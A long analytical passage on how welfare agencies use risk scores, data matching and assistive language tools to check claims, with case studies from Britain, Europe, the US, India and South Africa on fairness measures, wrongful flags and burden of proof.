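Moving the threshold changes the balance. The figures below are invented but typical of how such models behave.

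| Threshold | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims marked | True referrals | False referrals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 25% | 1,800 | 24,500 | 7% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 1,000 | 1,960 | 34% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.3% | 400 | 294 | 58% |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which no statistic can determine. If catching a wrong claim is worth *g* and checking a correct one costs *c*, a check is worthwhile when the risk is above *c* / (*c* + *g*). With a gain of £900 and a cost of £100, the threshold is 10%. An agency that counts its own staff time but ignores the harm to Ana of a week without money will set *c* too low and check too many people.

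The base rate matters as much as the threshold. If 20% of the claims were wrong instead of 2%, the same model would make 16,000 true referrals and 8,000 false ones, a precision of 67%. The National Audit Office reports that overpayments came to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, but a share of spending can be a misleading guide to the share of claims that are wrong. One household that was entitled to nothing adds as much to the 8.5% as ten households that received the same amount and were each overpaid by a tenth of it.

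### When two measures of fairness conflict

One test of a score's fairness is whether people with correct claims are equally likely to be referred in every group. Another is whether referrals are equally likely to be right in every group (equal precision). Both tests seem reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy both if the groups have different base rates.

Suppose two groups make 10,000 claims each, and 2% of claims are wrong in group A and 4% in group B. The model flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones in both groups, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because its precision is 14% in group A, with 160 true and 980 false referrals, and 25% in group B, with 320 true and 960 false referrals.

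The agency could try to raise precision in group A to 25%. If the model still caught 160 wrong claims there, it could mark only 480 correct ones, or 4.9% of them. But then a person with a correct claim would be twice as likely to face a check in group B as in group A. The reason is visible in the formula

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of wrong claims caught and *f* the share of correct claims marked. If *t* and *f* are equal across groups but *p* is not, precision must differ. Better data can reduce both kinds of error, but as long as the model makes mistakes, somebody has to decide which inequality is worse.

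The size of a gap also depends on how the agency measures it. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) proved that when agencies rank people into bands and serve the top band first until the budget runs out, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. They studied help that people want, such as housing, but the arithmetic also applies to checks that people would rather avoid. Suppose 29% of group A and 16% of group B fall in the top two bands, while 9% of group A and 1% of group B fall in the top band alone. If the agency checks both bands, group A is 1.8 times as likely to face a check. If it checks only the top band, group A is nine times as likely, even though the gap has narrowed from 13 percentage points to eight. Raising the threshold can therefore reduce checks in both groups while greatly increasing the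 ratio between them.

### The Universal Credit advances model

The DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is the best documented British example. Before the model was introduced, DWP staff paid an advance only after checking the claimant's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment. Online applications then attracted large-scale fraud, with about 100,000 suspect requests in 18 months. In 2024–25, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

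The model's direct results are small. About 7,000 rejections over three years saved less than £5 million, according to Schofield. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the saving since May 2022 at £4.4 million. The DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model.

The department also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but the timing makes that doubtful. According to Schofield's letter, early losses were £100–150 million over 18 months. The estimate for 2021–22 was £20–85 million. That financial year ended before May 2022, when the auditors start counting the model's use, though UKAuthority dates its first use to 2021–22. The estimate for 2024–25 is £0–60 million, which overlaps with the 2021–22 range. Other controls began over the same period, and Schofield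 attributes the larger, indirect savings to the controls as a whole.

The DWP's comparison with random selection is a better argument. The control group is a random sample of both high-risk and low-risk requests, and the model's referrals are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the sample. The fairness assessment describes the two parts of the sample as combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that the department samples both kinds of request at the same rate, since with a half-and-half split the ratio could never exceed two, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. If the rates are the same, 2.9 is the model's precision divided by the base rate.

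The department has published the ratio but neither of the two numbers behind it. Its upper estimate of £60 million is 7.5% of the money advanced. Precision would be about 22% if the same share of requests were fraudulent, and about 6% if 2% were. These figures are rough, but in either case the model mostly delays people who should be paid. At those levels of precision, 7,000 rejections would mean between about 32,000 and 120,000 referrals.

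#### Results by age and nationality

The fairness assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with the largest group in its category on how often the model referred its members and how often staff then rejected their requests.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
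| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The DWP advises caution about the dramatic figure for people aged 66 and over, which covers only 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were little more than half as likely to be correct. The DWP admits that for such groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

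The department's test of fairness is strange, however. The department treats a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction, so it approves the figures for couples, who have lower values on both. But the model refers couples nearly as often as single people, and those referrals are only a quarter as likely to be correct. Referrals of non-UK nationals are about as accurate as those of UK nationals, yet the department counts that result as an inconsistency that needs attention. If it compared only precision, it would flag the result for couples and not the one for non-UK nationals.

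Average precision can differ between groups even if everyone faces the same threshold, because one group may have more requests far above it. Comparing requests just above the threshold would be more informative. A referral also counts as correct when staff reject the request, so if staff are more suspicious of foreigners, the model will look more accurate about foreigners than it is.

Equal precision also doesn't protect foreign claimants with honest requests from extra checks. If one group is referred 2.27 times as often as another and its referrals are correct equally often, its members are also at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred and then approved. They wait, typically for a day, because of other people's fraud. In practice, the conflict between the two fairness measures is about whether this is acceptable.

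The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the matter and closed it in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the DWP showed the IMA classified information, which assured it that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. However, the 2.27 describes the model's output, and other features, such as a short history of living or working in Britain, can produce such a gap even if nationality is not an input. The published figure covers all foreign nationals, so the gap for EU citizens alone could be smaller.

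The department has no results for most protected characteristics, including race, sex and disability. It measures disparities only where at least 70% of claimants have answered its equality questions, and too few of those referred had done so. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the DWP may have built systems "untestable for discrimination". The fairness assessment also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

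The department already knew about the disparities. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the published assessment of July 2025, the DWP promised to retrain the model but kept it running. Trendall understood that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment". The permanent secretary sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment with that name on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The figures in the table predate the promised retraining, so they cannot show whether it worked.

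### Housing benefit and the new test on case reviews

Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such tools, reports that 68% of the claims the housing benefit score rated high-risk in its pilot involved an overpayment, but that after the pilot only 34% of full reviews led to any change in payment. Over three years, the score flagged almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount, about 200,000 more than expected. A fall in precision is unsurprising, because a pilot can concentrate on the highest scores, while a target of 400,000 cases forces the agency to review claims with lower scores, which are less likely to be wrong.

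A wrong referral here does more harm than a day's wait. The council demands documents, usually within a month, and can suspend and then cancel the benefit of someone who does not reply. A tenant who misses the letter could lose the benefit even if no one has found an error in the claim.

The DWP may soon use a model for a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, which checks whether people are getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a review can find underpayment as well as overpayment. By March 2025 some 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, fewer than the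 department expected.

The programme received £447 million over three years and saved an estimated £581 million. According to the National Audit Office, such estimates include overpayments that the department assumes would have continued into the future. A model that chose claims better could save money and spare many people a review, which explains the appeal of the live test that IBTimes UK disclosed in November 2026. But if the department trains the model on earlier case reviews, it will learn from claims that somebody had already picked as risky. And if the model looks only for overpayments, the reviews would be used to find debts rather than to check whether people are paid the right amount.

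The auditors counted four other models in development or testing in 2025. UKAuthority reported earlier pilots of models for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs.

### Amsterdam, Rotterdam, France and Sweden

Other European agencies have tried different remedies for bias in their scores. Amsterdam made the most careful attempt, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that needed closer review. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that left out nationality, gender and age. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect.

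MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported the results in 2025. In early tests, the model wrongly marked people with a migration background more often than others. Amsterdam reweighted the training data, which reduced this gap on old data, then ran the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model wrongly marked Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. Only the trial, with results measured by group, showed the city that its fix did not carry over to new applicants. Amsterdam abandoned the project.

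Rotterdam was the first to put its model into use. From 2017, the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 features, including gender, age, command of Dutch and caseworkers' notes on how people presented themselves. The city stopped using it in 2021, after its audit office warned about biased results. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model, ran invented claimants through it and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could move a person up the ranking.

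The French family benefits fund, CNAF, avoided one of the problems in Rotterdam by training its model on randomly selected audits. Every month it scores households that include about 32 million people. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier versions and found that low income, unemployment and living in a poorer area raised the score. Training on random audits can't prevent this, because the model is built to predict overpayments, and people whose income changes often are more likely to be overpaid by mistake. An accurate model can therefore still concentrate home visits and demands for documents on the poorest. In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

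Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to give risk scores to parents who claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed records of more than 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. These included a random sample, so the reporters could compare the people the model flagged with the actual pattern of errors. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency had rejected a similar criticism from the national inspectorate in 2018. It stopped using the model in 2025, while the Swedish data protection authority was examining it.

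### The agencies' case for scoring

An agency that stops using a risk score still has to choose whom to check. The DWP argues that it can't ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from everyone before paying an advance would burden all 1.4 million recipients. Checking at random would spare most people, but by the department's figures, staff would need 2.9 times as many checks to find the same number of fraudulent requests.

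Caseworkers' hunches are a weaker alternative to risk scores than critics sometimes admit. A caseworker who distrusts young men or foreign names may never write the reason down, and different offices will have different prejudices. A score applies one standard, and an outsider with the right data can measure its errors. The 2.27 figure for foreign nationals is known because the DWP could count its model's results, but no comparable figure exists for the suspicions of thousands of individual officials.

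This is a good argument for scores that agencies test and publish, but it is less persuasive for a secret one. The DWP withheld details in 17 fields of its transparency record, saying they could help fraudsters. That is plausible for the features and their weights. But Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports Amnesty's reply that nobody can change their race or disability to cheat a model. It is also hard to see how knowing the number of honest people referred last year would help a fraudster.

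Beating random selection is also a weak test, because almost any sensible rule, such as checking requests from accounts that several claimants share, would do better than chance. It is more useful to compare a model with the best simple rule or with experienced staff, and Amsterdam's model failed that comparison. A high hit rate alone does not make a tool worthwhile. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings from the advances model raise questions about its proportionality.

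### Checking the model instead of the file

The DWP calls human review "the ultimate safeguard" of its advances model. A reviewer can approve Ana's request, and hiding the score guards against automation bias. But the reviewer cannot undo the day's delay. A reviewer reading one file at a time also cannot discover that the model refers people in their late fifties too often, or that it misses wrong claims among those it does not refer. Those errors happen before the reviewer opens a file, so the agency has to look for them in the model.

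The most useful check is a random sample of claims that staff examine without knowing the score. It provides an estimate of the base rate, shows what the model misses and supplies labels that don't depend on whom staff suspected in the past. The DWP already examines random samples of its main benefits every year to estimate fraud and error, covering 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. Schofield told MPs that there was no formal random programme for advances, so the department could not give precise fraud figures. Yet it uses a random sample of advances to calculate the ratio of 2.9. The department could publish the fraud rate from that sample unless the sample is too small to give a reliable one, in which case the ratio is unreliable too.

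The sample also lets an agency properly test the score for each group. For each one, the agency should publish how many people it referred, how many of those people had correct claims, and how many wrong claims it missed. It should do this before launch and again in live use, since the bias in Amsterdam's system changed direction between the two. If referrals of one group are much less accurate, the agency should have to explain the difference or stop using the score for that group until it can.

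Responsibility belongs to whoever chose the target and the threshold. In housing benefit, councils send the letters and take the complaints, but the DWP decides that 400,000 people are risky enough to review, so it should answer for the reviews that find nothing. For advances, the DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the model's senior responsible owner, but the owner withholds the threshold and the number of referrals, so cannot be judged on them. The Public Accounts Committee has so far been the most effective forum for holding the DWP to account. It found that the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the DWP then agreed to publish its bias analysis, as the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* recounts. The employee who approves or declines an advance made none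 of these choices and should answer only for that decision.

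## Flags raised when records disagree

A flag is a factual claim about Ana's own case, such as "your employer reported £1,800 for May and you declared £900". She can answer it with a payslip, and a caseworker can settle whether it is right by looking at one file. A high risk score, by contrast, means that her claim resembles claims that went wrong in the past, which she has no way to disprove. Most flags come from *data matching*, comparing the records that two organisations hold about the same person.

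### How a data match works

1. **Link the records.** The program searches the other database for Ana. This is easy if both databases hold the same identity number and somebody typed it correctly. Otherwise the program compares names, dates of birth and addresses.
2. **Compare a field.** Ana's claim gives her May earnings as £900. The payroll record gives £1,800, because her employer reported the month twice.
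3. **Apply a tolerance.** Pay dates and rounding cause small differences all the time, so the program ignores them. If *d* is the declared figure, *r* the recorded figure and *t* the tolerance, it raises an alert when |*d* − *r*| > *t*. With a tolerance of £50, Ana's gap of £900 is far too big to ignore.
4. **Raise the alert.** The program opens a task for a caseworker or sends Ana a letter. In some systems it also changes her payment.

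Linking records involves an easily overlooked statistical judgement. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969. For each field, the designer estimates *m*, the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement on a field adds a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*) to the total, and the program links the records if the total passes a threshold.

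Suppose surnames agree in 95% of record pairs that describe the same person. Agreement on a surname held by one person in 10,000 then adds about 13 points to the match score, while agreement on one held by one person in 100 adds fewer than seven. A program that gives every surname the same weight will link too many people with common names. So a flag that looks like a plain fact can still depend on a score that estimates the chance that the two records describe one person.

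Data matching fails in three main ways, illustrated here with invented claimants. John Murphy, a cleaner, shares his name and year of birth with the owner of a building firm. The program links their records, and the cleaner gets a letter about undeclared profits that are actually the owner's.

Marek lost his job at a bakery in March. The bakery closed without telling the tax authority, so in June the payroll register still lists him as an employee. The program matches him to the correct entry, but the entry is out of date. Missing entries cause the same harm as outdated ones.

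Leila declared savings of £2,000, and her bank reports a balance of £21,000. Both figures are correct. The other £19,000 belongs to her aunt's estate, and Leila is holding it as executor until she can pay the heirs, so the mismatch doesn't affect her entitlement. Better data would have helped John and Marek, but Leila needs someone who knows the law to ask whose money it is.

Frequent matching multiplies these errors. If a correct claim has a 2% chance of a wrong flag each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. In practice the months are not independent, because a namesake or an old job tends to trigger the same wrong flag each time. Fewer people are then flagged, but they are flagged repeatedly.

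### The burden of proof after a flag

After an alert, the agency can investigate before it takes any action against the claimant, or it can stop payments and leave the claimant to argue for restoring them. It therefore matters who must check the alert, what the agency may do before that check, and who carries the burden of proof.

Agencies have a reasonable case for asking claimants for evidence. Ana has her payslips, only Leila knows whose money is in her account, and benefits law generally requires applicants to show that they qualify. But supplying evidence is different from carrying the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. The bakery has closed, so Marek cannot get a letter from it confirming that he doesn't work there. If he carries the burden, he loses his benefit unless he can prove this another way, whereas if the agency carries it,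 he keeps his benefit until someone shows that he still works there.

A fair process would require each side to supply the information it can more easily get. The agency should have to show that it has the right person and that the record is current, because claimants can't see other agencies' databases. It can then ask the claimant to explain something only she knows, such as the reason for a deposit. It should not treat a missing reply as an admission, since its letter may have gone to an old address.

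### Michigan's food assistance reviews

Michigan's health department uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, to check applications for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, MiCARA combines AI with rule-based indicators to find possible errors before the department approves a case. At least on paper, a flag has no effect until an eligibility specialist makes the decision. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool uses Google's Vertex AI platform and that David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators it could scan every case before money goes out. Staff could previously review only a small number by hand.

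A wrong flag in this arrangement should waste some staff time and perhaps delay a family's first payment. But nobody outside the department can tell how often that happens, because officials have not disclosed how many of MiCARA's flags are wrong. They have said the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake attributes that sum to all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 per case, while Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes it to about 1,500 of them, or about $100 per case. Because these are only potential errors, it is also unclear how many a specialist confirmed.

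Knezek told the senators that the tool helps staff go through cases line by line and can pick out the cases "most likely for fraud". A specialist can check a discrepancy on a particular line against the documents, but a prediction of fraud has all the difficulties of a risk score. Nevada uses a commercial product that openly combines the two. It looks for potential errors and gives each a risk score, so staff can start with the most likely ones. Nevada says the product has not caused any wrongful denials or delays.

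The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked for MiCARA's records in July 2026. *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) requests the tool's error rates, including those for applicants with limited English, the rules for reviewing flags, and any notice that tells applicants about the AI. It also asks whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A specialist who sees only "income inconsistent" has to rework the whole case or trust the tool, whereas an explanation such as "the March pay stub shows $400 more than the form" identifies the document to check.

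The ACLU also wants to know whether Michigan obtained federal approval. The Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, requires states to submit machine-learning tools for review before using them and to explain how they would audit a tool's individual actions if someone appealed. Such an audit would matter to a family whose application stalled, but the family would first have to know that a program had flagged the application. The department says it tells applicants that it may check their information through data matching and review.

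### British child benefit and missing return journeys

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit, which parents normally lose if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025 HMRC compared its list of claimants with Home Office travel records to find parents who had left and not come back. It suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants before writing to ask them for evidence that they still lived in the UK.

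The Guardian and The Detail, a news site in Belfast, reported that many of the flagged families had only been on holiday. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, then crossed the open land border, where nobody records arrivals. Other parents had booked flights but never boarded them.

Marek's problem also occurred on a national scale. HMRC took a missing return record as evidence that a family had not returned, although the travel data were never complete enough to support that. It had better evidence in its own payroll tax records, which showed whether a parent was still earning wages in Britain. According to the Guardian, HMRC checked these records during a pilot but dropped this step when it extended the scheme. After complaints, it apologised and made two changes that did not require better travel data. It restored the payroll check and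 began giving parents a month to reply before stopping their money.

### Ration cards in Telangana

Samagra Vedika, a system run by the Indian state of Telangana, links records from about 30 government databases to build a profile of each household. The state used it to find people with subsidised food cards who appeared to own cars or otherwise be too well off. The databases did not share an identity number for everyone, so the program often had to match people by name and address.

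Al Jazeera reported the results in 2024. One family lost its rations because the program linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to the car of a man called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials were supposed to verify such matches, but the reporters found that they tended to believe the database over the people in front of them. Families then had to prove the match wrong, and they had no practical way to do so because few people have a document showing that they own no car.

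Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and in 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered it to check the cancellations in the field. About 490,000 households applied. Of the first 205,734 applications the state examined, it found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5%. These households had gone without food they were entitled to, in some cases for years, because the state cancelled their cards without visiting them first. The 7.5% is not Samagra Vedika's error rate, because the program did not cause every cancellation, families' circumstances had changed in the meantime, and people who had died or given up did not apply.

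### South Africa's monthly bank check

South Africa has automated record matching, refusals and much of the appeals process for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020, during the Covid lockdown, and now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million working-age adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checks whether they appear in government databases of public employees, students, taxpayers and people covered by unemployment insurance.

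Those databases were badly out of date. In *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, May (2026) explains that SASSA's tax information lagged by 18 months because people file returns only once or twice a year, and that employers often failed to update the unemployment insurance records. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

SASSA sends the banks a file of names every month to get fresher data. Each bank adds up the previous month's deposits in a person's account and reports whether the total exceeds R624, the income limit for the grant. If the bank data and the government databases disagree, the rules give priority to the bank data.

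The bank check largely fixed the problem of old data but introduced Leila's problem. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 after she received R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that other deposits were loans or money for someone else. When people complained, SASSA's computer staff asked the bank's computer staff whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede told May that the chance of error was small, since the program only adds up deposits. He is probably right about the addition, which is what the complaints procedure checked, but Sibya's objection was that burial money is not income.

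An appeal could not help her much either, because the tribunal consults the same databases again and the regulations barred appellants from submitting new evidence. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that Jason Brickhill, a lawyer for the campaigners challenging the system, said there were a million appeals a month and that 99% of them fail. A tribunal that checks the same sources and hears nothing new will reject nearly everyone, whether or not the original refusals were right, so the failure rate reflects how the appeals work much more than how accurate the refusals were.

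Estimates of the wrongful denial rate are uncertain. Brickhill put the rate as high as 33%. The campaigners also relied on a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, which estimated that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. SALDRU reasoned that the unemployment data were one to two years old and that people often move in and out of work. Neither estimate is based on visits to a sample of refused applicants, and SALDRU's predates the present bank check.

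#### The ruling and the appeal

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. In the judgment, Twala (2025) declared the regulations behind both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, but the state argued that applicants should keep their details up to date. Twala called it "absurd" to place that duty on them, because the government owns the databases and must maintain them.

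He also defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, Sibya's R1,000 would not have counted as income, even if the bank reported it accurately. The order struck out the ban on new evidence in appeals and allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices.

Twala agreed with the state that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, but concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The National Treasury had argued that no other method could prove income as reliably as the bank check, that without it the grant would in effect go to everyone, and that a narrower definition of income could add up to R60 billion a year to the grant's cost. Twala considered the cost estimates speculative.

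The Department of Social Development's *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* announced that the government would appeal. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the department's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, argued that staff could never process 15 million people by hand and that payments would halt if the court forced a redesign. This is the state's strongest point, but officials could keep the automatic check and review only the flags that people dispute. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff, for a grant that costs about R3 billion a month.

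The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled as of 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The High Court's order is suspended in the meantime, so the monthly bank check continues. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is holding back its permanent replacement until the court rules. SASSA's contracts with six banks, which run to July 2027, also provide for a check every six months on recipients of other grants, including old-age and disability grants.

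### MiDAS and the automatic accusation

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, writes that the system accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and demanded the benefits back with penalties of 400%. Someone who had received $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000.

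MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as possible fraud, however small, and gave the claimant ten days to respond. It created some of the discrepancies itself by averaging people's income instead of using individual paychecks. Suppose a man earns $650 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and truthfully reports no earnings. His total of $3,250 averages out at $250 a week. A program that compares this average with his claim in week nine will find $250 that he seems to have hidden. (Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.)

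Even an accurate comparison could not have justified the accusation, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two wage figures does not prove it. Gilman notes that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and that the wording of its notices led people to admit to fraud unintentionally. Claimants who wanted a person to review their case had to appeal to an administrative law judge, who then had to consider a determination that nobody could explain.

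The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% of them, about 20,500, did not involve fraud. Michigan Advance attributes this review to the state's Auditor General. The 93% figure covers only the reviewed cases, though it is often applied to all 40,000 accusations. Some of the people found not to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

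More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy. In 2024, Michigan finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, according to Michigan Public. The settlement came about nine years after the accusations ended and averaged less than $7,000 per person before legal costs. A caseworker could have cleared up many of these discrepancies in minutes by phoning the employer.

### Flags that point at the agency

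All of these programs looked for money claimants should not have had. The same technique can find an agency's own mistakes. The burden of proof is hardly a problem in those cases, because the agency holds both records.

This kind of flag has an obvious use in South Africa. Twala recorded that between 10% and 15% of the people SASSA had approved were not receiving their grant each month. SASSA could compare its list of approvals with its list of completed payments and raise an alert for every name that appears only on the first. An official would then have to find out what happened to the money. If the alert was wrong, the official would see that the payment had gone through and close the alert, and no applicant would lose anything. The High Court ordered SASSA to investigate the delays and produce a plan, but that order is suspended along with the court's other orders.

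The way the designer writes the tolerance affects which errors the check finds. The rule |*d* − *r*| > *t* flags differences in both directions. If Ana declares £900 and her employer reports £600, the agency has probably paid her too little, and the rule will flag her case. Many fraud checks instead use *r* − *d* > *t*, which flags only income above the declared amount, so they miss Ana's underpayment. South Africa's bank check is also one-sided because the banks report only whether deposits exceed the limit.

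MiCARA could find underpayments as well as overpayments, since it checks cases before payment and the official SNAP error rate counts both. But Michigan's announced results do not separate the two, and Nevada's vendor has reported only the overpayments its product found. Matching can also find people who have never claimed. In 2024 the DWP used its records to write to about 120,000 pensioners who received housing benefit and might also qualify for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. Pensioners who were matched wrongly received a letter they did not need.

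### Bank account checks in Britain

The UK has given the DWP a power that resembles South Africa's bank check. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the department can send a bank a notice listing signs that a claimant may not qualify, such as savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit. The bank searches the accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their work. It sends back details of the accounts that match, but is not allowed to include the claimants' transactions. The search covers everyone on these benefits, whether or not the department suspects them of anything.

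British law treats the bank's answer as a reason to look further, while the South African rules treat it as close to conclusive. A person at the DWP must consider the information before the department changes or stops anyone's benefit. This requirement rules out a system like MiDAS. It would also have prevented the child benefit suspensions if it had applied to HMRC and staff had looked at the payroll records.

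The safeguard will depend on what that person can see. Leila's £21,000 would produce an alert showing the official her name and a balance above the limit. Without her transactions, the official couldn't tell from the bank's reply that most of the money belongs to her aunt's heirs, and would have to ask her. If the letter asking her went astray, the official would have looked first, as the Act requires, but would still have only the balance as evidence.

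## Tools that search, summarise and suggest for caseworkers

Assistive tools affect a claim by changing what the caseworker sees, much as the bank's reply does in Leila's case. The caseworker still decides, but if she reads a two-page software summary of a thousand-page file, the summary may determine her decision.

### Four tasks and how each one fails

Rosa, an invented claimant, cleaned hotel rooms until she injured her back, and has applied for a disability benefit. On page 612 of her 1,000-page file, a physiotherapist notes that she cannot sit for more than 20 minutes. The note matters because the agency may accept that she can't clean rooms but still refuse her on the ground that she could do a desk job.

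| Task | What the caseworker gets | How it can fail | Can the caseworker notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | A list of passages | A search for "sitting" misses a handwritten note | Only by reading the rest of the file |
| Summarising | A short account of the file | The account misstates page 612 or leaves it out | She can check a misstatement against the page, but an omission leaves nothing to check |
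| Answering a policy question | An answer, perhaps with a rule cited | The answer gives the general rule without the exception | Yes, if she reads the whole rule |
| Checking a draft | Alerts about her own text | The tool objects to a correct passage or overlooks a wrong one | She can dismiss a false alert, but an overlooked error stays hidden |

Omission is the most serious of these failures because a summary reads as if it were complete. Suppose ten passages in Rosa's file matter, and the tool includes each one 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that a summary contains all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four summaries in ten would omit at least one, even though the tool would score 95% on a test that counted passages.

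The missing passages may also be the ones that matter most. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language tools, including Llama 3.1, on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could help staff track a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, but they failed to detect developments that only someone with social work training would recognise, which is where the staff wanted help. Child welfare is a different field and Llama 3.1 is an old model, but disability files contain similar notes, and their importance depends on the legal question.

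When a caseworker asks a policy question, she can herself leave out a fact that affects the answer. One test question from Nava PBC, a company that builds software for government services, concerned a child who lives with the client only during the summer. If the caseworker types just "a child who lives with the client", the answer may fit what she typed but be wrong for the family.

### Fast tracks and medical records at the Social Security Administration

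The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs US retirement and disability benefits, has used predictive models for decades. It receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. State examiners make the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then for review by the agency's Appeals Council.

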